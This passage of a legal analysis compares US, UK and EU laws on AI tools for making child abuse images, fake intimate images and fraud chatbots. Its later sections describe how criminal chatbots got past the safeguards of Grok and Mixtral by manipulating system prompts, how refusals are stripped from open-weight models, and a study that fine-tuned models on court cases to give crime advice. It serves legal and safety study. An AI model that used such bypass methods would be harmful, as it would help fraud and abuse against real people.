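Most states have extended their laws on images instead of banning tools. WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a table of state laws, describes an Arizona law that covers AI images of actual minors and a broader Texas law, SB 20, that applies whether or not the child exists. The table warns that laws like the Texas one may conflict with *Free Speech Coalition*. In 2025, North Dakota expanded its definition of a minor to include computer-generated minors, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026).

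Texas's HB 581 also covers some tools, but it sets requirements for commercial websites that offer the public a tool for creating "artificial sexual material" harmful to minors, so it would not apply to a person who keeps an adapter on a laptop.

No other state appears to have copied Tennessee's wording. The table is not conclusive evidence of this, because it lists Tennessee's 2024 law on AI images but omits the 2025 Act.

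### Applying the Act to the abuse-image adapter

The adapter's maker would probably be guilty of the Class B offence. The maker possesses illegal training photographs, which are also evidence of what the adapter was for. The adapter has no known lawful use. An expert could test its effect by comparing the base generator's output with and without it.

The maker might argue that the adapter creates nothing by itself. Tennessee's Act lacks the words "or part thereof", which settle this question under § 1201. But the argument would probably fail, because "digital tools" is a broad phrase and the adapter's only function is to change the images that a generator makes. The argument would be stronger for a program that only sorts training photographs. NewsTalk 98.7's *Legislation Cracking Down on AI-Generated Child Porn Signed into TN Law* reported that the law covers technology designed to "create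 or facilitate the creation" of such images, but the statute does not mention facilitating.

A person who downloaded the adapter from the forum would have trouble denying that they knew its purpose. If someone reposted it on an ordinary sharing site with a description that mentioned only a lighting style, a downloader could honestly be mistaken about its purpose. The adapter would still be a tool designed for abuse, but the prosecution would have to show that this downloader knew that, for example from the images it produced.

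### Applying it to a general image generator

A base image generator that can produce illegal images is not "designed for the purpose" of producing them. Its developer trained it on broad data, and people use it for illustration and advertising. Failing to remove some abuse photographs from millions of training images would suggest carelessness rather than design.

The law on abuse-image software has no exception for general-purpose software and no word such as "solely" or "primarily", so a prosecutor could argue that one criminal purpose among several is enough. That would matter most for a model whose maker deliberately trained it for both lawful pornography and abuse images. The legislature could have made this clearer, as it did in other laws. Tennessee's ban on hunting by remote-controlled gun, which animallaw.info's *Computer-Assisted Hunting from Remote Locations* dates to 2005, exempts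 people who provide only general-purpose software, as Counsel Stack's *§ 70-4-503* (2026) shows. Another Tennessee law from 2025 uses the phrase "intended solely for use" for devices that turn a firearm into a machine gun, according to Tennessee Courts' *CIP 2025 Legislative Update* (2025).

Anderegg's alleged equipment would be a difficult case under the Act. Stable Diffusion is a general image generator, and the components that improve its depiction of genitals may well have been made for lawful images of adults. Prosecutors say he got images of children by writing prompts that asked for children and excluded adults. His messages and the images would count against him under the first two factors, but they show how he used the software, not what it was designed to do. A prosecutor could argue that he produced a new tool by combining the parts, like the addict's homemade injection kit under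 the Model Act. But the Model Act also covered objects that people merely use or intend to use with drugs, and Tennessee's Act has no equivalent wording.

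## Britain's two 2026 offences for image generators

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains two offences for image generators, with different tests. Section 72 covers tools for making child abuse images, and liability depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. Section 99 covers tools for making fake intimate images of adults, and liability depends on how a reasonable person would see the maker's or supplier's conduct. Tennessee has one offence for abuse-image tools, and it is unclear whether liability there depends on the tool's design or the owner's intent.

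### Why the government wanted a new offence

Making, possessing or sharing child abuse images was already a crime in Britain, even if an AI model had produced them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders were training ready-made image models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one child, and selling the fine-tuned models to other offenders. The government's stated reason for section 72 is that these models were not themselves illegal.

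That was true of merely having such a model, but supplying one was already legally risky. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something that could help a crime, while believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will help. Someone supplying a model on an offender forum would almost certainly believe both. Prosecutors might also have tried the Protection of Children Act 1978, under which a photograph includes electronic data that is "capable of conversion into a photograph". But that phrase fits a compressed picture file much better than a set of model weights, which can produce millions of different pictures, but only when someone runs the model. Section 72 avoids this argument and also covers people who keep a model without passing it on.

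The factsheet relies on figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, which assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of them in the most serious legal category. It also found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. More searching could explain part of the rise, but probably not a more than 250-fold increase.

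Most of these figures count images, and it is rarely possible to tell which model made an image. The Oxford study by Hawkins and colleagues counted models instead and identified almost 35,000 deepfake models, most of them on the sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of them depicted women, from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a model took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

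The study does not show how many people used these models to make intimate images. Many descriptions suggested that use, but a model of an actress's face can also make harmless images, such as a picture for a birthday card. The market has since changed, as Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Still, the study shows that fine-tuned models of real women were common and easy to get when Parliament began considering the bill.

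### Section 72: what someone made the tool to do

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the main statute on sexual offences in England and Wales. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. A person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing to create child abuse images, or with the aim of "facilitating" their creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in this way is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

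The phrase "made or adapted" also appears in section 25 of the Theft Act, but there it only helps to prove what the holder of a burglary tool intended. In section 72 it determines whether the tool is unlawful. A person can therefore be convicted for keeping an abuse-image model out of curiosity, but this offence does not cover planning to make abuse images with an ordinary image generator.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights are electronic information, so they are covered even if they are not a computer program, a point a defendant might dispute under Germany's law on hacking tools. The House of Lords added services in March 2026, so a website that generates abuse images for its customers is covered even if it doesn't give them the model. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones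 welcoming the change because people increasingly use AI through remote servers instead of programs on their own computers.

The word "facilitating" extends the offence further. Suppose a man collects lawful holiday photographs of a neighbour's child and prepares them for training a model to generate abuse images. The collection is electronic information that he made to help create abuse images, so a court could convict him before any training took place if the prosecution proved that purpose. Tennessee's law does not mention facilitating, so it might not apply to him.

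The images covered include photographs, realistic fakes and "prohibited images" of children, a category in English law that includes some drawings and cartoons. Section 72 therefore applies to a model that makes only animated pictures of imaginary children. An American ban that broad would conflict with *Free Speech Coalition* unless limited to obscene images.

A person who possessed or supplied the tool has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone who received the tool without asking for it has a separate defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who made or adapted the tool has neither defence, presumably because they chose what it was for.

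Section 72 requires the defendant to persuade the court of their ignorance, whereas in Tennessee the prosecution has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly. Section 72 is also harder on downloaders than the same Act's rule for car-theft devices, under which a defendant only has to raise a real doubt. The words "cause to suspect" resemble a defence in the older law on possessing indecent photographs of children. Unlike the content of a photograph, a model's purpose can't be seen by looking at its weights, so a downloader's "cause to suspect" will usually have to come from the description, the website or the images the model produces.

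### Section 99: how a reasonable person would see it

The government had announced a plan to ban nudification tools, which create fake nude pictures of real people, before a scandal over Grok made the issue urgent. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to post an edited version showing her in a bikini or wearing even less, and thousands did so. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, told the Lords that at least 23,000 of the images featured children. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had projected that figure from a sample.

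On 12 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the government would ban nudification apps, according to RUSI's *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*. She also promised to bring into force the offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed in 2025. The law firm Kingsley Napley says earlier statutes covered people who share, threaten to share, create or request such images. Section 99 applies to people who make and supply the tools.

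Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 66I to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, making it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering "all the circumstances", would conclude that the thing was made, adapted, supplied or offered for that use. Makers and suppliers have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

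According to the definition reproduced by Mills & Reeve, another law firm, a purported intimate image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show an adult in an intimate state. Consent is not part of the definition, so an app that helps adults make fake nude pictures of themselves falls within the basic offence. Its maker has to rely on having taken all reasonable steps to prevent other uses, perhaps by checking that each user is the person in the photograph.

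| | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Child abuse images, including some drawings | Realistic fake images of adults in an intimate state |
| Making, adapting and supplying | Yes | Yes |
| Possession | Yes | No |
| How a court decides what the tool is for | What someone made or adapted it to do | What a reasonable person would think the maker or supplier is doing |
| Main defence | Not knowing and having no cause to suspect; not for makers | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
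| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |

The Lords also voted to make it an offence to possess a nudification tool, but the government opposed this. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, argued in April that a possession offence would make little difference because people use many of these tools online and never possess them (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). Her argument works for apps and websites but not for adapters, which people must download to run at home. The models in the Oxford study were all downloadable. Under section 99, the person who uploads such a model may commit an offence, but the people who download it do not unless they make or request an image, or pass the model on.

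### Whether leaving out "primarily" brings in general-purpose models

The American laws on drug pipes and copy protection use the word "primarily", but neither British section does. A prosecutor might therefore argue that a general-purpose image generator is covered because making abuse images is one of the things it can do.

That argument probably fails under section 72. English courts have decades of experience with almost the same words in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which bans carrying offensive weapons in public. The 1953 Act covers an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", and also any article the carrier intends to use that way. Nobody makes kitchen knives to injure people, so the prosecution has to prove the carrier's intention. Parliament left that second category out of section 72. An ordinary image generator, like a kitchen knife, can be used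 for a crime its maker did not design it for.

Parliament can base an offence on capability, as it did in section 9A of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. That section makes it an offence to supply an article that "may be used" to take illegal drugs, if the supplier believes that someone will unlawfully use it that way. Section 72 has no phrase equivalent to "may be used".

Case law on "adapted" also helps to separate fine-tuning from ordinary use. In *R v Formosa* (1991), a prohibited weapons case, the defendant had filled an empty washing-up liquid bottle with acid. The Court of Appeal held that the bottle was not adapted for discharging a noxious liquid, because filling it did not alter it. By the same reasoning, typing even a criminal request into an image generator does not adapt the generator, but fine-tuning does, because it changes the weights.

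The absence of the word "primarily" matters more for models deliberately made for several purposes. In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that flick knives are made for causing injury, although people can also use them to cut string. Lawful uses therefore do not exempt an article whose design shows a harmful purpose. If someone trained an image model on both lawful pornography and abuse photographs, it would be no defence that most of the training data or output was lawful, though it might be if the law said "primarily".

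Politicians have described section 72 as narrower than it is. Kidron told the Lords that it covered only files that people had "deliberately and exclusively created" to make abuse images. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets offenders who optimise models for abuse. But the section does not contain the word "exclusively" or exempt developers as a group. Under *Pepper v Hart* (1993), English courts can use a minister's clear statement to Parliament to resolve an ambiguity, but Kidron was not a minister and the factsheet came out after the bill became law. The words "made or adapted for use" are the main protection for developers of general-purpose models.

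Section 99 is harder to predict. The words "for use as" also suggest a purpose, so a company that sells photo-editing software should be safe even if some customers make fake nudes with it. But a court must consider "all the circumstances", which can change after the product is finished. Relevant evidence could include the advertising, how easily the tool produces intimate images, and how many complaints the supplier has received. A reasonable person might see nothing wrong with a general image editor at launch, but think differently once the company learns that people are using it to undress thousands of women and leaves the feature on.

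The defence of taking all reasonable steps gives some support to this broader reading. A company whose only product is an app for undressing strangers could hardly ever use it, since the obvious step would be to close the app. A general-purpose company could use it more easily, by pointing to its filters and testing. However, the defence also makes sense for apps that adults use on their own pictures, so it does not prove that Parliament meant to include general-purpose models.

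Under the American drug-pipe test in *Posters 'N' Things*, an item's status depended on what customers in general were likely to do with it. A reasonable person applying section 99 would consider customers, but also what the supplier did to attract or stop dishonest ones. A supplier with mostly honest users could still be guilty if it advertised to people who wanted to make nude images of their classmates. A supplier might be acquitted, even with many dishonest users, if it had done everything it reasonably could to stop them.

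### Sharing sites and hosts

The two sections have nearly identical rules for internet companies. A company does not commit an offence merely by carrying a user's data across a network or keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery. A company that stores users' files, such as a model-sharing site, is protected if it did not know that a file was an unlawful generator when the user uploaded it, and if it promptly removed the file or blocked access once it found out.

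These rules protect a sharing site more than the people who use it. Someone who downloads an abuse-image adapter cannot use ignorance as a defence if they had cause to suspect what it was, whereas a site with the same suspicions keeps its protection until it actually knows. The site does not have to inspect every upload, and inspection would often reveal little because weights and descriptions can be uninformative. A detailed complaint from the police or the Internet Watch Foundation would probably give the site that knowledge, but a vague remark in a comment thread probably would not.

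The protection covers storing and transmitting data, not running a model. Some sharing sites let visitors generate images on the site with models that other users have uploaded. If one of those models is an abuse-image adapter, the site is arguably supplying a service for making abuse images, and it would have to prove that it had no cause to suspect this. Sites that run uploaded models therefore have more reason to check them than sites that only store them.

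Company managers can also be personally guilty if the company commits either offence with their consent or connivance. A separate offence in the Act covers people who run, moderate or write code for online services with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. It would apply to the administrators of a forum where offenders exchange adapters, even if they had never handled one.

### Permission to test

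Under both sections, a person has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. This would protect a police analyst who studies the abuse-image adapter, whereas Tennessee's law has no exemption for her. A charity or university researcher could also try to rely on the defence, because its wording is not limited to the police. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the regulator that enforces online safety law, have their own defences.

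The most direct way for an AI company to find out whether an image model can produce child abuse images is to prompt it for one, but making the image is a crime even if the company deletes it immediately. The Act therefore includes a technology testing defence. According to the factsheet, it lets the Secretary of State permit suitable organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing what the models can do. A minister told the Lords that the defence would let companies test their safeguards, find weaknesses and design out harmful inputs.

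The defence depends on authorisation. A large developer can apply for permission and wait for it, but a student who wants to check a small open-weight model probably can't. The student would have to rely on the broader defence of preventing crime, and persuade a court of that purpose after being charged. This is less reassuring than the German reading of the hacking-tool law, which leaves dual-use programs outside the offence.

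### Baroness Kidron's amendment on general-purpose models

Kidron welcomed section 72 but thought it missed most of the problem. She told the Lords that the government had narrowed her proposal so much that it no longer covered most service providers. In her view, the testing defence allowed companies to look for risks when it should have required them to. According to Parallel Parliament, she also cited Stanford researchers who had found abuse images in data used to train Stable Diffusion. As in Tennessee, carelessly training a model on such images would not by itself make it an unlawful tool.

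Her answer was Amendment 209, which the Lords debated on 2 March 2026. It would have required every provider of an online service, including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use the service to make child abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it. Providers covered by the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would have reported to Ofcom, and the rest to the National Crime Agency. A provider outside the Act that failed to agree to those steps or carry them out could have faced a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

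A company would have breached this duty of care by failing to check for a foreseeable risk, and prosecutors would not have needed to prove that anyone built the model for abuse. Section 72, by contrast, gives a general-purpose developer no reason to check. Lord Pannick, a barrister, added that a duty of care would help parents sue for damages.

The amendment had weaknesses. Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that Lord Davies, for the Conservative opposition, asked what standard companies' self-assessments would have to meet and what would happen if one was superficial. Companies had a duty to act only if they identified a risk, which gave them an incentive not to find one. The text also referred to providers of online services. That fitted a company running an image generator on its own servers, but it was less clear whether it covered a developer that had published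 model weights and had no further contact with users.

The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the amendment duplicated the Online Safety Act and could create legal uncertainty. He said the police should spend their resources on arresting offenders and Ofcom should remain the main regulator. The government had published its own amendment that day to bring more AI chatbots under the Act. Kidron objected that officials had told her it covered only chatbots, and that nobody could assure her it would cover image models. She lost the vote 145 to 121. The official record, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), lists only 11 Conservatives among her supporters, which fits her complaint that the opposition was failing to act.

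On 18 March the Lords voted 83 to 64 for the government's alternative, a power for ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. They also passed Kidron's separate amendments on harmful chatbots. On 14 April, Jones asked the Commons to reject Kidron's amendments. She argued that regulation suits chatbots better than criminal law does and can reach foreign companies. She offered a report to Parliament by the end of 2026 on progress towards the new regulations. She also objected that Kidron's amendments would not cover image generators that make intimate images of women without consent. That criticism was fair, but the government had opposed Amendment 209, which did cover image generators, although only for child abuse images.

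The bill became law on 29 April. The new sections on abuse-image generators contain no duty to assess risks. Regulations that ministers have yet to write will largely determine how far general-purpose models must be safeguarded against this misuse.

### What is in force

Section 99 took effect on 29 June 2026. Jones told the Commons that once the offence was in force, the Online Safety Act would require social media companies to take down content that supplies nudification tools and would require search engines to make such tools harder to find.

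The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, its police guidance on the new offence, on 15 October 2026. The guidance is non-statutory, so it can help officers decide what to investigate but can't change what a court must find. As of early December 2026, no charge under section 99 appears to have become public.

Section 72, the more serious offence with the longer sentence, does not appear to be in force yet. It takes effect only when the Secretary of State sets a date, and the official online version of the statute still marks it as prospective. Section 99 can't be used instead because it covers only images that appear to show adults. For now, someone who keeps an abuse-image model but has no images may not be committing an offence, though police who find such a model will often find illegal images as well.

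### The European Union's ban

The European Union has chosen to regulate the product instead of creating a criminal offence. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement to add nudification to the practices the EU's AI Act prohibits. The agreed ban covers AI systems that make child abuse images, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to companies that put a system on the market either for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images.

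Under the second part of the AI Act's ban, a company that supplies a general-purpose system can break the rule through poor safeguards, even if it did not supply the system "for use as" a nudification tool. Section 99 might also cover such a company, but only if courts interpret it that way. In Britain, the prosecution must show what the tool was for before the question of reasonable steps arises. Breaking the AI Act leads to fines instead of prison, which makes it easier to justify a rule that covers careless companies as well as malicious ones.

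### Applying both sections to the abuse-image adapter

Once section 72 is in force, it will clearly cover the abuse-image adapter. The adapter is electronic information, and its training photographs show what its maker made it to do. Its neutral name would not protect the maker, and neither would the fact that it produces nothing without a base model, because it only has to facilitate the creation of images.

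The adapter's name could help someone who downloaded it. A person who found it on an ordinary sharing site, believed the description about lighting, and deleted the file as soon as it produced an abuse image would have a good defence, but would have to prove it. A member of the offender forum would not have that defence, because the forum would give them cause to suspect what the file was for.

Section 99 does not cover the adapter if its images appear to show only children. It might cover a similar adapter trained on photographs of an abuse survivor who is now an adult. Baroness Benjamin told the Lords that offenders are making images of survivors at their present age. A single adapter could therefore fall under both sections, depending on the age of the person in the images it was made to produce.

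### Applying both sections to the model behind Grok

xAI trained the image model behind Grok to make pictures of all kinds. Section 72 would not cover it, even if users made thousands of child abuse images with it, unless xAI had made or adapted it for that use. Failing to prevent a use is not the same as designing for it. The same is true of an open-weight generator such as Stable Diffusion, although a stranger who fine-tunes it for abuse images would commit the offence.

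Under section 99, a court should distinguish between the model and the service. The model alone is a set of weights that can generate almost any image. The service that caused the scandal let anyone upload or reply to a photograph of a real woman, removed much of her clothing on request, and posted the result in public. A reasonable person would be much more likely to think that service was supplied for making intimate images, especially once the company knew what was happening.

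The company's conduct would then matter a great deal. Kidron said that people had reported the risk as early as July 2025, so the company would find it hard to argue that the misuse was unexpected. In mid-January 2026, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block would be useful evidence that the company took reasonable steps after that date, but a prosecutor would ask why it had not done so before releasing the feature.

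Section 99 cannot be used to prosecute anyone over the scandal itself, because it did not exist at the time. If the same thing happened today, prosecutors would still face two difficulties. First, many of the pictures showed women in bikinis, and English law generally defines an intimate state by sexual activity, nudity, underwear or see-through clothing, so an ordinary bikini may not be enough. Second, section 99 expressly covers acts abroad by British nationals and British companies, but xAI is American, so prosecutors would have to argue that it supplies its service in England when someone there uses it.

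Jones treated Grok as a problem for regulators, telling the Commons that it was a general-purpose chatbot that would have to remove illegal images under the extended Online Safety Act or face action by Ofcom. According to Kidron, Ofcom had said that under the existing law it could act against X for distributing the images but not against Grok for making them. The government's reliance on future regulations suggests that ministers did not expect section 99 to cover Grok, although the section's wording allows prosecutors to try to apply it.

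## Chatbots sold to criminals and models with refusals removed

News reports use the phrase "uncensored AI" both for chatbots that sellers advertise to fraudsters and for open-weight models that people publish for users who don't want refusals. The evidence of purpose is very different in the two cases. A seller on a hacker forum has usually announced a criminal purpose, even though the seller may not have altered any model. People who publish models they have altered to remove refusals often have no criminal reason for doing so.

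### What the criminal chatbots run on

WormGPT went on sale in June 2023 as a chatbot for writing malicious software and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight language model from 2021. According to the security company SOCRadar, its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on malicious code, accounts of how to exploit software flaws, and phishing templates. A subscription cost about 60 to 100 euros a month.

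WormGPT's creator was a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. By August 2023, after customers had tried to make ransomware and phishing scams with the chatbot, he was adding restrictions and calling it "a more controlled environment", according to the journalist Brian Krebs, whose reporting Dissent (2023) relays in *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service ‘WormGPT’*. He shut it down that year after the publicity, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025).

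If the creator told the truth about his training data, WormGPT was a derivative deliberately trained for crime. But the claim was also a sales pitch. A seller can charge more for a specially trained model than for a renamed free one, and buyers can't easily tell which one they are getting.

Two later products that used the WormGPT name seem to have involved no fine-tuning. The security company Cato Networks found them on a hacker forum in 2025. One passed its customers' requests to Grok through xAI's paid developer API, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* reports that both got around the models' original safeguards by manipulating the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before each user's message. Rapid7's *AI Goes on Offense* calls them wrappers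 around mainstream models.

FraudGPT, which Rapid7 lists among the malicious models that followed WormGPT, is harder to classify because there appears to be no reliable public account of what it ran on. Of the best-known criminal chatbots, only the original WormGPT is reported to have been fine-tuned for crime, and that report comes from its seller.

### When the criminal design is outside the model

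A legal test based only on a model's weights would miss most of these products. The seller of the Grok version never had the weights, and xAI served the same model to its honest customers. An expert who compared the Mixtral version with the original might find no difference.

Free hacking tools often work the same way. 10a Labs describes a GitHub user who published a hacking chatbot and a malware generator, both running on the same general-purpose model with its refusals removed. The user had not trained the model further. The malicious part was in the prompts, interface and connections to other programs.

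Using an ordinary model does not protect a chatbot seller if the law covers more than models. In England, section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article while either knowing that it is "designed or adapted for use" in connection with fraud or intending someone to use it for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The Act's definition of "article" includes programs and electronic data, so a court could treat the chatbot's system prompt and interface as the article, even if the underlying model is ordinary.

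A wrapper may even be easier to prosecute than a fine-tuned model, because jurors can't read a model's weights but can read a system prompt, which is usually in plain language. If the prompt tells the model to impersonate a bank's fraud department and keep the victim from calling the bank, the prosecution hardly needs an expert. But the prompt is normally on the seller's server, so investigators have to seize the server or persuade someone to hand over a copy.

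### The EvilTokens arrests

The first arrests of people accused of running a major criminal chatbot service appear to have come in the EvilTokens case. EvilTokens opened in February 2026 and sold access through Telegram for $1,500, plus a recurring $500 subscription. It helped customers break into business email accounts and gave them a chatbot to search the stolen mail. About 1,000 people used it, and investigators linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue.

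Microsoft obtained a US court order on 15 September and, with its partners, seized 50 websites. Three days later London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of money laundering and the section 7 offence of making articles for use in fraud. Police released both on bail. No charges appear to have become public by early December 2026.

In *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, Greig (2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson saying that EvilTokens drew on several AI models. Microsoft did not say that anyone had fine-tuned them. But the service came with ready-made prompts for finding discussions of wire transfers, identifying an organisation's "money movers" and choosing the best people to impersonate. If the case reaches court, those prompts would be strong evidence that the service was designed for fraud, whatever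 models it used.

There appears to be no public record of WormGPT's creator being arrested, or of anyone being convicted of making a criminal chatbot. Courts have therefore not yet decided whether instructions added to a lawful model can be a criminal tool.

### How many refusal-stripped models are public

People can remove the refusals from open-weight models, and since late 2025 this has taken little expertise. Publishers often label the modified models "uncensored" or "abliterated", a word for models altered by one specific method.

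The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) is a US government-supported research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. In September 2026, NCITE (2026) put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. The NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) found over 6,000 listed on Hugging Face in May, compared with about 600 in 2024. NPR credited NCITE with a different finding, that abliterated models outnumber those altered by other methods.

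Broader searches find more uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified over 11,000 by tracing how models and datasets were related. 10a Labs found 12,360 relevant pages on Hugging Face by early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were for original altered models, 8,164 were for compressed copies of such models, and the rest were for merged models and datasets. So there are probably thousands of distinct altered models, with an average of more than two compressed copies each.

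These counts are rough because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the pages and did not check its accuracy against human judgments. A label also doesn't prove that a model's refusals are gone. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 models cited by 10a Labs, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A court that relied on a model's name would miss cases where the maker had failed to remove all the refusals.

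### Who publishes them

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had published original altered models. Of these, 61% had published only one, while 22 accounts produced 31% of the models. Output rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after a program that automates the alterations appeared in late 2025.

People other than the original publishers usually make the compressed copies. Only 24% of the original publishers also redistributed models, and three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed copies. One of the three belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, about 6% of them uncensored. The owner of another chose models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Under a law that punishes people for knowingly supplying a criminal tool, the student could plausibly say that he had never looked at most of the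 files. The second owner could not deny knowing that the models lacked refusals, but could have known that without knowing that people would use them for crime. The second account has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although copies of its files remain elsewhere.

Some established companies publish models with refusals removed. World Wide Technology's Cyber Range, which trains computer security staff, has an abliterated model on its Hugging Face page. Venice.ai sells access to both uncensored and mainstream models, and paid a well-known developer to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Venice reported that this version refused only 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used this model or Venice's service. They included coding assistants, security tools and at least one WormGPT clone, so the same supplier can serve both ordinary programmers and people building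 a criminal chatbot.

### The uses people claim and the uses researchers can see

Supporters give several lawful reasons for wanting models without refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch bad actors and aid cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said that police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. The developer of a popular program for removing refusals compared AI to a search engine and objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. A more ordinary reason is that mainstream chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests.

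The best evidence of actual use is the 1,643 public applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub. General chatbots made up 37% of them, security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each, and 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories. The document programs support the claim that there is lawful demand, perhaps because medical or police records can trigger refusals. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, but some of these may not involve crime, because its definition covered content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards.

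Evidence of criminal use is mostly anecdotal. NPR reported that when a cybercrime forum user wanted to make scam calls with AI, someone recommended a program that removes refusals. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, cites more than 30 real plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help, but that figure covers AI tools in general.

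Demonstrations of these models can be more persuasive than they should be. In September 2026, NCITE let members of Congress and their staff question abliterated models in a House hearing room. One staffer asked for a terrorist attack plan, received it, and asked whether to go ahead. The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." The exchange showed that the model would give dangerous answers, but not why anyone made it or how most people use it.

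### A Korean experiment with criminal case law

In *On the Consideration of AI Openness*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested whether public court records could be used to make open-weight models give advice on committing crimes. Courts publish judgments so people can see how the law works, but a judgment in a fraud case may also explain in detail how the fraud was committed.

The researchers built one dataset of 200 questions and answers from 200 Korean judgments, covering ways to commit crimes and to get a lighter sentence. A second dataset drew on 600 fraud cases. AI models drafted much of the text, which the researchers then revised. For comparison, they used an existing set of about 29,000 Korean questions and answers on subjects such as racism, drugs and gambling. It included many unethical answers but did not draw on case law.

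They fine-tuned three popular open-weight models on various combinations of this data. Lawyers then scored the smallest model's answers to 16 questions about crime:

| Training data | Ethics | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.4 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 200 answers from court cases | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| General unethical answers | 1.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

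Fine-tuning on the general unethical answers made the model much more likely to discuss crime, but its answers were no more informative. Fine-tuning on the court cases made the answers more informative, but there were so few examples that the model wrote badly. The model trained on both discussed crime readily, wrote fluently and gave more information.

The largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2 with 72 billion weights, gave a different result. Another AI model, GPT-4o, scored Qwen2's answers to 100 questions for informativeness on a five-point scale. The average was 1.56 for the original model, 3.90 after training on the general unethical answers alone, and 4.84 after adding the 600 fraud cases. About 70% of the improvement came without the fraud cases, which suggests that the original model already contained much of the information and had mainly been refusing to give it.

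A lawyer's scores were much lower than GPT-4o's. They rose from 1.15 for the original model to 2.90 for the version trained on both datasets. On the researchers' scale, a 3 means fairly specific information that anyone could easily find, for example with an internet search, so the final model looks far less dangerous by the lawyer's scores than by GPT-4o's. The lawyer did not score the version trained only on general unethical answers, so the estimate of 70% depends on GPT-4o's scores.

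Article 32 of South Korea's Penal Code punishes accessories, people who help someone else commit a crime, and the country's Supreme Court has held that the help need not be physical. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person who markets a model that teaches criminal methods could be an accessory. But on the majority view, an accessory is guilty only if the main offender acts, so the model's maker can't be punished as an accessory if a user asks how to run a phone scam and then does nothing. Kim and colleagues also say little about what the maker must know or intend, which would probably be the main dispute in a real case.

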